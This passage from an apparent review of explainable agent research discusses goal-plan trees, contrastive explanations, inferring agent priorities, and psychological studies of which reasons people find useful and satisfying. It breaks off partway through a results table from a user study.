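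Comparing sequences by length is also misleading when some actions are riskier or slower than others. For example, a delivery robot might take a longer corridor to the office to avoid a crowd. The program would find a justification for this only if avoiding the crowd were one of the principles.

### Reading reasons off a goal-plan tree

An agent can explain itself without inferring its goals from its actions. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, shows how a BDI agent can find its reasons in a *goal-plan tree*, a diagram that lists its goals, the alternative ways to reach each one, and the actions each way requires. In the paper's example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee and has three ways to get it.

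| Option | Available if | Steps | Coffee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | Bad | Free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in her office | Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee | Good | Free |
| Shop | Jo has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good | High |

Getting a card is itself a goal with two options, which are to use one's own card or to borrow a colleague's.

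Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works through a case in which the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was not in her office. When someone asks "Why did you get your own card?", the algorithm produces six factors:

| Factor | Type | Why the algorithm includes it |
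|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | Getting the card was part of this goal |
| I had my own card | Belief | The action requires it |
| A staff card was available | Belief | The kitchen option requires it |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | This ruled out the office |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Both cards were available |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | The shop was also available |

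The algorithm finds the desires by starting at the action and moving up the tree. It leaves out any goal that offers a choice, because the option the agent chose is more informative. For example, "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies that the agent wanted coffee.

The beliefs come from three places. The first is the preconditions of the action and of the actions before it, except those that an earlier step in the plan was certain to make true. For example, an agent that gets coffee at the shop doesn't need to explain that it was at the shop, since going there was part of the plan. The second is the conditions that made the chosen options available, and the third is the failed conditions that ruled out other options.

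The valuings cover the available options that the agent didn't choose. The agent's money affects the six factors, although it isn't one of them. If the agent had been broke, its explanation would have been "I had no money" instead of "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee." It would have drunk the same bad coffee either way, but the listener learns something about its tastes only from the explanation that gives a preference.

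Winikoff's trees also cover choices that don't express a preference. If a program tries its options in a fixed order and takes the first available one, the algorithm reports only the conditions that ruled out the earlier options. It is enough to give the reason the chosen option was available when the options are mutually exclusive.

Six factors are a lot for such a small action, and none of them is the fact that the kitchen coffee machine needs a card. A contrastive question reduces the list to two, but Winikoff's algorithm would still leave the machine out.

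### Preparation and failed attempts

*Why Bad Coffee?* includes a kind of factor, which Winikoff and colleagues call a preparatory reason, that does mention the machine. It has the form "I did this in order to be able to do that later." It applies if the earlier action brings about a precondition of the later one, and if the later action can happen only after the earlier one. The kitchen machine works only for someone who has a card, so the agent explains getting one by saying "I needed a card to get coffee from the kitchen."

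These connections can form chains, and an algorithm that follows them can explain that the household robot went to the dishwasher because doing so would eventually allow it to load the dishwasher. The outside observer's program leaves out this explanation by precondition.

Goal-plan trees can also explain behaviour that looks wasteful because an earlier step failed. Suppose Jo goes to Ann's office for coffee, but she has left for a meeting by the time he arrives, so he goes to the shop. A colleague who saw him walk past the shop to the office and back might be puzzled. When a step fails, the agent goes back up the tree to the nearest goal with another option and tries that. The explanation includes the failed attempt. Jo went to the shop because he had money, prefers good coffee to bad, and had tried and failed to get coffee from Ann's office.

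An observer who looked only for the shortest route to coffee would have trouble explaining Jo's walk to the office. The walk made sense because Jo believed Ann was in her office, but the observer couldn't see that belief.

However, the agent can report only what its designers put in the tree. If the blocks robot had the plan "put A on B whenever both are clear", it could explain its misplaced first move by citing the goal of having A on B and the precondition that both blocks were clear. This explanation would accurately describe a bad plan, and it would be more useful to the programmer than being told that the move had no justification, because it shows what needs fixing.

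### Whose ranking counts

Both algorithms have to compare how important different goals are. Jo cares most about the quality of the coffee, then about saving money, then about not having to walk far. Winikoff and colleagues label each option with its quality, price and distance, so the agent can explain why it preferred one to another. If nothing can outweigh quality, the agent explains a trip to the shop by saying that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most. If other attributes can outweigh quality, it can also explain that it chose the kitchen, despite the poorer coffee, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

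That explanation has the same structure as the ones Botelho and colleagues were looking for. In both, the explainer acknowledges that the action set back something important and then describes what the agent gained. In two surveys, Winikoff and colleagues found that people tended to prefer explanations that included valuings.

A valuing is less informative without these labels. In the six-factor example, the agent chose the kitchen when the shop was also available, and the algorithm infers from this choice that the agent preferred the kitchen, so "I chose it because I preferred it" adds very little. This explanation may even be false, if the program picked an option at random and its designers drew the tree as though it had a preference.

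Where a designer puts a rule also affects whether the agent's explanation mentions how it ranks its options. Suppose the delivery robot can either deliver its parcel or recharge when its battery is low, and it ranks recharging higher. It will explain that its battery was low and that it preferred recharging to delivering. If the designer instead makes a well-charged battery a precondition for delivering, the robot will behave the same way but explain that its battery was too low to deliver. The second explanation makes recharging sound necessary, although someone still had to choose the battery threshold.

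In an example from Winikoff's study, a rescue drone has agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. Its full explanation is that its battery is low, it has a goal of supporting search and rescue, it isn't at the charging station, and it hasn't received any new requests. The responder might reasonably ask why the drone put charging before guiding him, but none of these four factors compares the two.

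Botelho and colleagues define importance as importance to the agent, but they chose the ranking in their test themselves, and a different ranking would have changed the results. If goals had ranked above orders, having A on B would have justified the first move, because the move achieved that goal immediately. The second move would have lost one of its two justifications, because the order would have been less important than the goal the robot gave up. If goals and orders had ranked equally, the first move would have had one justification and the second two.

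So the claim that the first move had no justification depends on the ranking as well as on what the robot did. An observer who doesn't know the agent's ranking has to guess it or use his own preferences. If he finds no justification, the agent may have made a mistake, or it may have different priorities. For example, someone who puts traffic laws above everything else will find no goal that justifies the actions of the man who drove his friend to hospital, even if he knows where the man was going.

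An explanation that states the agent's ranking lets the observer understand the action and still judge it by his own ranking. Jo's colleague can understand that Jo chose the kitchen because it was cheaper and closer, and still think Jo should have paid for better coffee. The owner of a delivery robot can also change its ranking if he would rather have his parcels on time.

### Inferring an agent's priorities from its behaviour

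If an agent can't report its ranking, an observer might be able to infer it. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) proposes doing this with policy graphs, which record how often an agent takes each action in each situation and what happens next. She describes a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle suddenly cuts in from the left. The car brakes hard and stops. It could instead have slowed gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to give way.

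The existing method can explain that the car strongly intended to avoid collisions and that stopping helped it do so. But it treats the car as having either a single goal or several independent ones. Montese wants an explanation that covers both goals: the car meant to change lanes and stay safe, believed it could do both, and put safety first when the other vehicle appeared.

The difficulty is that an intention, as policy graphs measure it, combines what the agent tends to choose with what its surroundings allow. The probability of each step in the graph is a product:

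P(action and next situation | situation) = P(action | situation) × P(next situation | situation, action)

The first term on the right depends on the agent, and the second depends on the world. Suppose a car in a certain situation tries to change lanes 5% of the time, and 95% of its attempts succeed. Its intention to change lanes is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A car that tries 95% of the time and succeeds in 5% of its attempts has the same intention. The intention value therefore doesn't distinguish a car that seems to have other priorities from one that keeps trying to change lanes but usually can't.

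Montese solves this by also calculating a *potential intention*, which is the highest value the intention could have if the agent chose every action with that one goal in mind. It is 0.95 for the first car and 0.05 for the second. When the potential intention is high and the actual intention is low, the agent could have pursued the goal but usually doesn't, which suggests that it cares more about something else. When both are low, the observer learns very little about the agent's priorities.

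Montese plans to use these comparisons to find which of an agent's priorities are general and which apply only in certain situations. For example, a car might put comfort above speed on an empty road, but safety above both near other vehicles. She also wants to work out whether pursuing one goal helps another, hinders it or makes no difference. This should help explain the actions of agents like the robot with the tray, which make sense only when the observer considers several goals together.

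The work is still in progress, and the method may struggle with rare events. To calculate a potential intention, the observer has to know what would happen if the agent took actions it seldom takes. If the car always brakes when another vehicle cuts in, the graph has no record of what happens when it keeps going. The observer then can't tell whether the car could have changed lanes safely, so he can't decide whether it gave up the lane change for safety.

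Bennett's requirement that an explanation should allow new predictions applies to priorities too, so the observer should infer the car's ranking from other occasions and check whether it predicts what the car did on this one. The 120 runs in the blocks world could be used for such a test, with a program inferring the robot's ranking from 119 runs and using it to look for justifications in the remaining one.

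## Choosing between a goal, a precondition and a preference

An agent that looks up its reasons for an action usually finds more than a listener wants to hear. The coffee agent had six for getting its own staff card: one goal, three beliefs and two preferences. All six are true, so the agent needs another way to choose which to mention. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, proposed that explanations depend on what people compare an event with and on the constraints of conversation. The best reason to give may therefore depend on the question, even when the causes are the same.

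### Easy actions and hard ones

A goal is the obvious thing to mention. If Jo wants coffee and can't get it in one place, he will try another, so his goal explains why he ends up with a cup, however he gets it. Psychologists call it *equifinality* when different routes lead to the same end.

*Constraints on equifinality* (McClure, Densley and colleagues, 2001) reports two studies in which participants judged how well goals and preconditions explained desirable events, some moderate and some extreme. They also rated how probable each event was and how much control the person had over it. Participants rated goals as better explanations of common events, but rated preconditions as good or better for extreme ones. They thought people had less control over the extreme events, and the amount of control predicted how well they thought a goal explained an event. This is reasonable. For example, wanting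 to win a lottery doesn't explain why someone won, because everyone who lost wanted to win too.

Difficulty also affects which question people ask. In *When people explain difficult actions, is the causal question how or why?*, McClure, Hilton and colleagues (2001) chose actions that required substantial preconditions and described the people who did them as rich, poor or neither. Participants picked the question that would best help them explain the action. They asked "why" and gave explanations by goals more often when the people were rich, and asked "how" and gave explanations by preconditions more often when the people were poor. A second study, which added everyday ways of asking, found that an action's difficulty influences which question people ask, and that the question in turn predicts which explanation they prefer.

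Both patterns may come from something more general. In four studies reported in *Covariational influences on goal-based explanation*, Sutton and McClure (2001) found that people preferred whichever cause *covaried* with the action, meaning that it tended to be present when the action happened and absent when it didn't. People had no general preference for goals. Suppose everyone in Jo's department wants coffee at eleven but only half have a staff card. Having a card then separates the people who get kitchen coffee from those who don't, so it is the better explanation. If everyone has a card and only half want coffee, the goal is the better explanation. Similarly, most rich people can afford an expensive purchase, so they differ in whether they want it. Poor people are more likely to differ in whether they have the money.

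These experiments should be applied to the dishwasher robot with some care. Sutton and McClure treat preconditions as enabling factors, such as having the money to buy something. But the robot's door was shut, and it had to get it open. An unmet precondition becomes a goal for the agent, so citing the shut door can answer a "why" question in a way that citing money already in the bank usually can't.

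An explanation must also distinguish what the agent believes about its preconditions from whether they hold. Boonzaier, McClure and Sutton (2005), in *Distinguishing the effects of beliefs and preconditions*, described people whose beliefs about their own abilities sometimes contradicted the facts. Observers relied on the beliefs to infer the person's goals, and mainly on the facts to predict whether the person would succeed. So if the robot wrongly registers the door as shut, its belief explains the trip, but an owner who wants to know whether the cups will get washed needs to know that the door is open.

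### Fixed patterns in early agents

The first BDI agents that could explain themselves chose their reasons in the same way whatever the question. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, published by Maaike Harbers and her colleagues in 2010, used fixed patterns to extract reasons from a goal-plan tree, according to Winikoff. One such pattern might be to give the goal directly above the action. Wang and colleagues credit the same work with showing that users' understanding depends on how abstract the stated goals are. For example, "I wanted to open the door" and "I wanted to clean the kitchen" can both be true explanations of the same trip without being equally helpful.

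In 2017 Frank Kaptein and three colleagues compared goals and beliefs as explanations of a robot's actions, for both children and adults. Winikoff notes that the results of this study, Harbers's study and a 2010 study by Joost Broekens and colleagues sometimes depended on the scenario. If a goal is the best reason in one scenario and a belief is the best in another, a program that always gives the same type of reason will sometimes be wrong.

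### Filtering by the unchosen alternative

Winikoff's contrastive algorithm uses the foil, the alternative the listener had in mind, to decide which reasons to keep. The paths up the goal-plan tree from the action and the foil meet at the *fork*, the choice that separated the two. The goals above the fork would have been the same either way, so they can't explain the difference.

The algorithm starts from the rules for a full explanation and narrows them:

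1. It keeps a goal only if the goal is above the action and not also above the foil.
2. It keeps the preconditions of the action itself and drops those of earlier actions.
3. It keeps a condition that made an option available only if the option is below the fork.
4. It keeps a failed condition only if the condition ruled out an option at the fork or at a choice below it.
5. It keeps a preference only if the agent exercised it at the fork or at a choice below it.

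The second rule relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which describe how cooperative speakers decide what to say. Winikoff argues that someone who asks about an action implies it was the first one they found unexpected, because if an earlier action had puzzled them, they would have asked about that.

Suppose someone asks the coffee agent, "Why did you get your own card rather than a colleague's?" The two options diverge at the goal of getting a staff card, because either would have achieved it.

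| Factor | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | No | A colleague's card would have served this goal too |
| I had my own card | Yes | The action itself requires it |
| A staff card was available | No | This made the kitchen possible with either card |
| Ann was not in her office | No | This ruled out an option above the fork |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Yes | This was the choice at the fork |
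| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | The agent made this choice above the fork |

The answer is now "I had my own card, and I preferred it to a colleague's."

A further rule applies to programs that try their options in a fixed order. Suppose an agent looks first for kitchen coffee, then for office coffee, and goes to the shop only if neither is available. If asked why it went to the shop rather than to Ann's office, it should say that Ann was out. It should not mention the missing staff card, because that ruled out the kitchen, an earlier option that has nothing to do with the choice between office and shop.

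The filter is less selective with other foils. Suppose the question is "Why did you get your own card rather than go to the shop?" The fork is now the goal of getting coffee, at the top of the tree. The filter keeps the goal of kitchen coffee, because going to the shop wouldn't have served it. It also keeps the agent's own card, the availability of a card and the preference for kitchen coffee. But the fourth and fifth rules also keep Ann's absence and the preference for one card over another, since the agent faced those choices at the fork or below it. The filter therefore keeps all six factors, although the last two have nothing to do with the shop. The algorithm could drop Ann's absence if, at the fork, it considered only the option that contains the foil, as it partly does for options in a fixed order.

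### When nobody states the foil

When the question is just "Why did you do that?", Winikoff's algorithm works out what the foil might have been. Ideally, any action the agent could have taken instead would be a valid foil. Checking this would mean searching everything the agent might have done, so Winikoff uses a shortcut. The action and the foil must both lie under some goal that offers a choice, and each must be a possible first step of its own option.

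The algorithm produces an explanation for each valid foil and combines them, so it drops a factor only if the factor is irrelevant to every foil. This is cautious because the listener could have had any of the foils in mind, but it can undo the filtering. Getting one's own card has three valid foils: borrowing a card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The explanation for the shop contains all six factors, so the combined explanation does too, and "Why did you get your own card?" gets the same long answer as before.

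The shortcut also leaves some actions with no valid foil. Going to the kitchen has none because it is the second step of its option, after getting a card, so the definition makes its combined explanation empty. This makes sense for a listener who watched the agent get the card and had no questions about it. But a colleague who meets Jo in the corridor and asks why he is going to the kitchen may never have seen the card, and the program would have to give her the full explanation instead.

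Guessing the wrong foil can also produce a short explanation that doesn't answer the user's question. When the rescue drone flies towards a charging station, its contrastive explanation is that it did this instead of charging the battery because it was not at the station. This explains why it travelled before charging, but the first responder is more likely to wonder why the drone isn't guiding him. If he named guiding as the foil, the low battery should return to the explanation, because it is a reason to charge but not to guide. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

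### How much shorter the answers get

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, and every goal had two to five branches. He based these limits on a 22-node tree from Broekens and colleagues. For each action in each tree, his program generated a run in which the agent took that action, choosing conditions at random where the tree allowed it. It then compared the number of factors in the full explanation with the number in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

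Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same, so the reduction was greater for longer explanations. Winikoff also found substantial reductions in two existing trees, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics. For the question about the two cards, the contrastive explanation is a third as long as the full one.

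This is good evidence that naming a foil shortens explanations, at least for trees of about this size. It doesn't show how much the algorithm saves when the listener leaves the foil unstated, because every comparison in the test used one particular foil. The coffee example suggests that the saving could sometimes be nothing. A count of factors also can't show whether the right ones remain. (Winikoff tested that separately, with people.)

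### What people found useful in a kitchen

Wang and colleagues asked people directly which reasons they wanted. Their 33 participants were students, doctoral researchers and faculty members from several academic institutions, and 70% were between 25 and 34. In an online survey, participants saw a still image of a robot in a kitchen and read about a household task in which the robot did something likely to be unexpected. Each participant answered at least three of the six scenarios, which gave 120 responses.

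For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like the robot to explain itself. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.93 to 5.62. The odds are the probability of wanting an explanation divided by the probability of not wanting one. If the researchers entered the ratings as 1 to 5, their regression gives a probability of about 42% for someone not surprised at all, 71% for a rating of 2, and 89% for a rating of 3. A robot that explained itself only to surprised people would therefore disappoint many others who also wanted an explanation. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the regression appears to treat the 120 responses as independent, although each participant gave several.

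Participants then rated the usefulness of six explanations of the robot's action, again from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The specific action | 1.53 | 0.88 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 | 0.89 |
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 | 0.87 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 | 1.01 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 | 1.09 |
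| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 | 1.20 |

Wang and colleagues use "key contextual factors" to mean the beliefs or conditions behind the robot's current plan, such as a shut door. They found support for all four of their hypotheses: surprise makes people want explanations, explanations with contextual factors are the most useful, these explanations should identify the key factors clearly, and they should leave out redundant actions.

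The evidence is strongest for including the context. Contextual factors averaged 2.79 points higher than the goal, a difference of more than three standard deviations. The case for leaving out the redundant action is weaker, because including it lowered the average rating by only 0.32 points, and Wang and colleagues draw their conclusion from the averages without reporting a test of the difference. Participants also rated all six explanations of the same action, so someone who had just read one that mentions the shut door may have given a lower score to one that only repeats the task than if they had read it alone.

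### Collecting the conditions behind an action

Wang and colleagues turned these results into a procedure, Algorithm 2, that chooses the content of an explanation. In their BDI robot, each plan has a *context condition*, which must be true for the robot to adopt the plan, and a body, which is a list of actions or smaller plans. An intention is the *parent* of any smaller intention it contains.

To explain an action, the algorithm does three things:

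1. It collects the context conditions of the intentions above the action.
2. Starting with the action itself, it goes through the remaining steps of the current plan until it finds one that changes any of those conditions.
3. It returns the conditions, along with the steps from the action up to and including the one that changes a condition. If no step does, it returns the rest of the plan.

The second step finds what the action was leading up to. Driving to the dishwasher doesn't change the state of its door but opening the door does, so the explanation should be that the door is shut and the robot is going there to open it.

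The published definition doesn't quite produce this result. Wang and colleagues define the parent intentions as the current intention's direct parent, that parent's parent and so on, up to the top. The algorithm collects conditions only from these, not from the current intention itself. In their example, the robot's current intention is to open the dishwasher if needed, and the parent intention is to store a used cup. The shut door is the condition for opening the dishwasher, so the algorithm skips it.

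Suppose the condition for storing a cup is that a used cup is on the table, and the plan for opening the dishwasher has two steps.

| | Definition as published | Current intention included |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions collected | A used cup is on the table | A used cup is on the table; the door is shut |
| First step that changes one | None | Open the door |
| Steps returned | Go to the dishwasher, open the door | Go to the dishwasher, open the door |

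The steps are the same here only because the plan is short. The published version gives the cup as the reason for the trip, which the owner already knows, and leaves out the door. If an intention has no parent, the published version collects no conditions and returns all the remaining steps. This looks like a notation mistake, since the accompanying text describes the algorithm as collecting conditions from the action's own intention as well as its parents. Adding the current intention to the set fixes it.

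A second gap, which is harder to repair, is that the algorithm collects the conditions for adopting plans but not the preconditions of individual actions, even though the robot's model includes both. One such precondition is that the robot needs empty hands to open the dishwasher. Unless the explanation mentions this, the shut door doesn't explain why the robot left the cup until later. In the survey, the dishwasher explanation that listed the robot's beliefs did include "I cannot open the dishwasher while holding items", but Algorithm 2 would include it only if a programmer had written it into the condition for a plan.

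The survey came before the algorithm and used six general types of explanation, so its scores show what kind of content people want and don't measure how well the algorithm supplies it.

### What the listener already knows

Goals scored low in the kitchen survey, although loading cups into a dishwasher is the kind of ordinary, easily controlled action that McClure and colleagues found goals explain best. Participants had just read what task the robot was doing, so the explanation "I am loading the cups" gave them no new information. Someone who hears only that a person did something may not already know the goal.

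Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993) argued in *Attribution in conversational context* that psychologists can't understand everyday explanations without considering how they function in conversation as answers to "why" questions. They studied mutual knowledge, which is what the speaker and listener both know and can take for granted. On this view, speakers should leave out causes the listener already knows and give one that fills a gap in the listener's knowledge.

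In the delivery robot example, telling the observer that the robot was going to recharge removed nearly all the surprise of its turn away from the office. Telling him that it is delivering the parcel would only repeat a known goal, and would raise the surprisal slightly, from 5.3 bits to 5.6. This is because the explanation rules out a fault, which would have made the turn more likely. Both explanations cite a goal, so the low score in the survey is no reason for agents to stop mentioning goals in general.

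The explanations that did well in the survey also included goals. Wang and colleagues conclude that people want to hear both the intention behind the confusing action and the relevant circumstances. For the trip to the dishwasher, that intention is to open the door, which is a much more immediate goal than loading the cups and one the owner couldn't have assumed.

Telling people what they already know may do some harm. In a later study, from 2019, Kaptein and colleagues tested explanations in a health application for children with type 1 diabetes. Winikoff reports that participants who received explanations were less likely to follow the system's recommendations. The researchers speculated that this was because the explanations told participants things they already knew, though nobody has confirmed it.

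A reason should therefore help explain why the agent chose its action over the foil, and the listener should not already know it. Winikoff's filter applies a version of the first requirement but does not track what the listener knows. Wang and colleagues' robot can keep a separate list of expected actions for each user, but it uses the list only to decide when to explain, not what to include. An agent could meet both requirements by filtering its reasons by the foil and then removing those it has good grounds to think the listener knows.

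An explanation can also leave out too much. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni propose that people judge explanations of behaviour by their simplicity and their *rational support*, which is how far the explanation makes the behaviour sensible for a rational agent. They tested this account partly with explanations that varied in what a person liked and disliked. Simplicity and rational support can conflict, because a shorter explanation may omit the reason that made the action sensible. For example, "I preferred kitchen coffee" is very simple, but a colleague who knows how bad the kitchen coffee is will probably need to hear that it was free.

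An explanation can leave out whatever the listener can fill in. The owner who asked the robot to load the cups may need to hear only about the shut door and the robot's hands. A housemate who comes in later and finds the robot at the dishwasher knows nothing about the cups. For her, "I'm loading the cups" may be enough, since she never expected the robot to go to the table first. She would not learn the robot's goal from the explanation meant for the owner.

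## What makes an explanation satisfying

The robot's owner may be satisfied when it tells him that the dishwasher door was shut, even though he still doesn't know why it opened the door before it fetched the cup. Psychologists have identified several things that make people feel satisfied with an explanation. They have also found that people can feel satisfied without learning much, so researchers who want to know whether an agent's explanations work need to measure more than satisfaction.

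### Satisfaction, understanding, trust and prediction

Studies of explanation measure at least four things. In the dishwasher case, a researcher might measure them like this:

| Measure | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Asks the owner whether the explanation seems clear, complete and useful |
| Understanding | Asks him to explain the robot's plan in his own words, and compares his account with the plan |
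| Trust | Asks whether he would let the robot load his best glasses, or watches whether he does |
| Prediction | Asks what the robot will do next time, when the door is already open |

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that satisfying explanations help users form a good *mental model*, which is the user's own picture of how the system works. A good mental model then helps users trust the system appropriately and work well with it. They also mention research in which some of these links failed. In one study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

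Trust differs from the other three because more of it isn't always better. A user may be right to trust a robot with cups but not with glasses. If an explanation makes people trust an agent more, researchers still have to show that the added trust is warranted.

### The satisfaction scale

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. They measure it with eight statements that users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Four cover whether the user understands how the system works, and whether the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail and seems complete. The other four cover whether the explanation tells the user how to use the system, is useful to their goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust it. Researchers still use the scale, and *Explaining AI Without Code*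 (2026) has the same eight statements with small changes in wording.

All eight record the user's opinion. A user who doesn't know what an explanation leaves out can agree that it is complete, as the owner might with "the door was shut".

The statements are also about whole systems, so they don't suit explanations of single actions very well. "I can't open the door with my hands full" answers the owner's question well, but he can't learn from it how accurate the robot is. If a researcher simply added up the ratings, the explanation would get a lower score for leaving that out.

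An early version of the scale had a ninth statement, that the explanation contains irrelevant details. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it because many reviewers found it confusing. None of the remaining statements directly penalises an explanation for being too long.

*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) says the satisfaction scale was validated by experts and in pilot studies, but the evidence is thin. At a meeting of researchers on explainable AI, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Their judgments show that specialists find the statements relevant. To test whether the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight students and junior researchers to rate explanations of things such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large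 difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, but with so few people it fell just short of statistical significance.

The published numbers also contain mistakes. Eight ratings from 1 to 5 can't add up to more than 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale or a different scoring method. The test statistic of 0.455 doesn't fit the reported p-value of just under 0.08, although 4.55 would.

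A bigger problem is that the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as false statements. Readers can see that an explanation is sparse even if they know nothing about the subject, so the test doesn't show whether a detailed, fluent but wrong explanation would also score low on the scale. In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman and colleagues again present satisfaction alongside separate measures of mental models, trust and performance.

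### Simple, broad and informative explanations

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has studied which explanations people prefer when several would fit. In experiments published in 2007, she asked participants to explain why an alien had two symptoms. A single disease could have caused both, or two diseases could have caused one each. People preferred the single disease when nothing else favoured the pair. When Lombrozo told them how common each disease was, they still needed disproportionately strong evidence to choose the pair. Choosing a simple but unlikely explanation could also lead people to overestimate how common the single disease was.

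The same preference could mislead someone watching a delivery robot. Suppose the robot turns away from the office and its display goes dark. A low battery would explain both events, and so would a crowded corridor together with a faulty display. Say the battery runs low on 1 trip in 100, the corridor is crowded on 1 in 5, and the display fails on 1 in 10. If crowding and display failures are unrelated, both occur on 1 trip in 50, twice as often as a low battery. Lombrozo's results suggest that many people would still blame the battery.

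In 2017, Pacer and Lombrozo reported that people judge an explanation's simplicity by how many causes it leaves unexplained rather than how many it mentions. "The battery was low because the night was cold" mentions two causes, but the cold explains the low battery, so only the cold is left unexplained. An agent can therefore add a step to a chain of reasons without making its explanation seem more complicated. Adding a second, unrelated reason is more likely to make people dislike the explanation.

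People also like broad explanations, which account for more of what happened. In a 1993 study by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall, participants read about a woman who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant, which covers all three facts, to explanations that covered only one. The driver's story about his friend's appendix is broad in the same way.

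Emily Liquin and Lombrozo looked at new and useful information in five studies published in 2022. People were more satisfied with an explanation when they thought they had learned something useful from it, and the last study suggested that this impression partly caused their satisfaction. More satisfied people were also more curious about related questions. However, when Liquin and Lombrozo tested learning with multiple-choice questions or by asking people to recall the explanation, they found only weak evidence that it was related to satisfaction.

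People like explanations that refer to a more fundamental science, even when the reference adds nothing. This preference had puzzled earlier researchers, and the impression of learning also accounted for it. A robot might get higher ratings for the same reason if it mentions its "occupancy grid" instead of saying that something was in the way.

### What the asker wants to do with the answer

An explanation can be simple, broad and new to the listener and still be useless for what they want to do. Leake (1991), in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, imagines a company whose managers promise not to lay anyone off. A week later, rumours spread that they will lay off 20% of the staff. A worker who wants to find another job before the next round needs a warning sign, such as a falling share price. A politician who wants to end the layoffs needs a cause that the government controls, such as high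 taxes. The owner of another factory, who wants to learn from the decision, needs to know the managers' goals and how they ranked them. All three explanations could be true, but none would be enough for the other two people.

Leake lists nine such purposes but doesn't claim that the list is complete. He also built a program, ACCEPTER, that reads short news stories, detects events that conflict with its expectations and evaluates explanations of them. The user selects an explanation and specifies its purpose.

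One story concerns Swale, a racehorse that died unexpectedly at the peak of his career. The explanation is that he had an inherited heart defect and raced with it. Suppose an owner wants to use this to predict deaths among her other horses. ACCEPTER has four tests for predictions:

- The causes must make the outcome likely.
- They must happen early enough to give a useful warning.
- At least one of them must be unusual.
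- The user must be able to find out about them.

The heart defect makes the last test difficult because, unlike racing, it can't be seen. If the user insists on causes that people can observe directly, as someone betting at the track would, ACCEPTER rejects the explanation. If the user is an owner willing to have a vet test her horses, the program searches its memory for a suitable test, finds the electrocardiogram, and accepts the explanation.

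People may also ask about the delivery robot's detour for different reasons. The person waiting for the parcel probably wants to know when it will arrive, so she needs to know how long recharging takes. A technician who wants to prevent further detours needs to know why the battery ran down. The answer "My battery was low" is true, but it isn't much use to either of them.

Leake supports his theory with examples instead of experiments on people's judgements, and ACCEPTER handled only about 20 stories and 30 explanations. ACCEPTER also can't work out the user's purpose for itself. An agent could learn that purpose from a checklist that Hoffman and colleagues designed, on which users mark why they want an explanation. The reasons include wanting to know what the system will do next, why it didn't make some other decision, or what they missed when it surprised them.

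### Explanations from robots and cars

In 2020, Stange and Kopp tested explanations from a social robot whose behaviour seemed intentional but was sometimes surprising or undesirable. The robot named its action, gave a reason for it, or combined the two in a causal explanation. All three made its behaviour seem more understandable and desirable. Naming the action helped about as much as giving a reason, and combining them helped most.

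Surprisingly, naming the action helped, even though that kind of explanation scored lowest in Wang and colleagues' kitchen survey. This may be because the survey participants already knew the robot's task, while someone watching a real robot may not be able to tell what it is doing. Stange and Kopp also asked people to rate the robot's behaviour, whereas Wang and colleagues asked how useful the explanation was.

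For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), Balint Gyevnar and his colleagues asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle did in 14 scenarios, then asked more than 350 others to judge the explanations. The judges rated explanations that gave a purpose, such as changing lanes to reach an exit, above *counterfactual* ones, which describe what the car would have done if something had been different. The more an explanation seemed to be about a purpose, the higher they rated its quality, and their ratings of purpose predicted quality better than their ratings of other features.

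People wrote these explanations freely, so the ones that gave a purpose may also have been better in other ways. Purposes probably did better here than goals did in the kitchen survey because someone who sees a car change lanes usually has to guess where it is going.

### When a full explanation does worse than none

Winikoff tested whether people benefit from the explanations his algorithms produce. He recruited 161 people online and excluded those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104, or about 35 in each of three groups. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones (which keep only the reasons that bear on the foil), and the third received none. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone.

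The groups that received explanations rated them for quality using a questionnaire adapted from Hoffman and colleagues. All three groups rated their trust in each system and said whether it had done what it should. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for every scenario and said which they preferred.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference, contrastive or full | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |
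| Rated quality, contrastive against full | No significant difference in any scenario |
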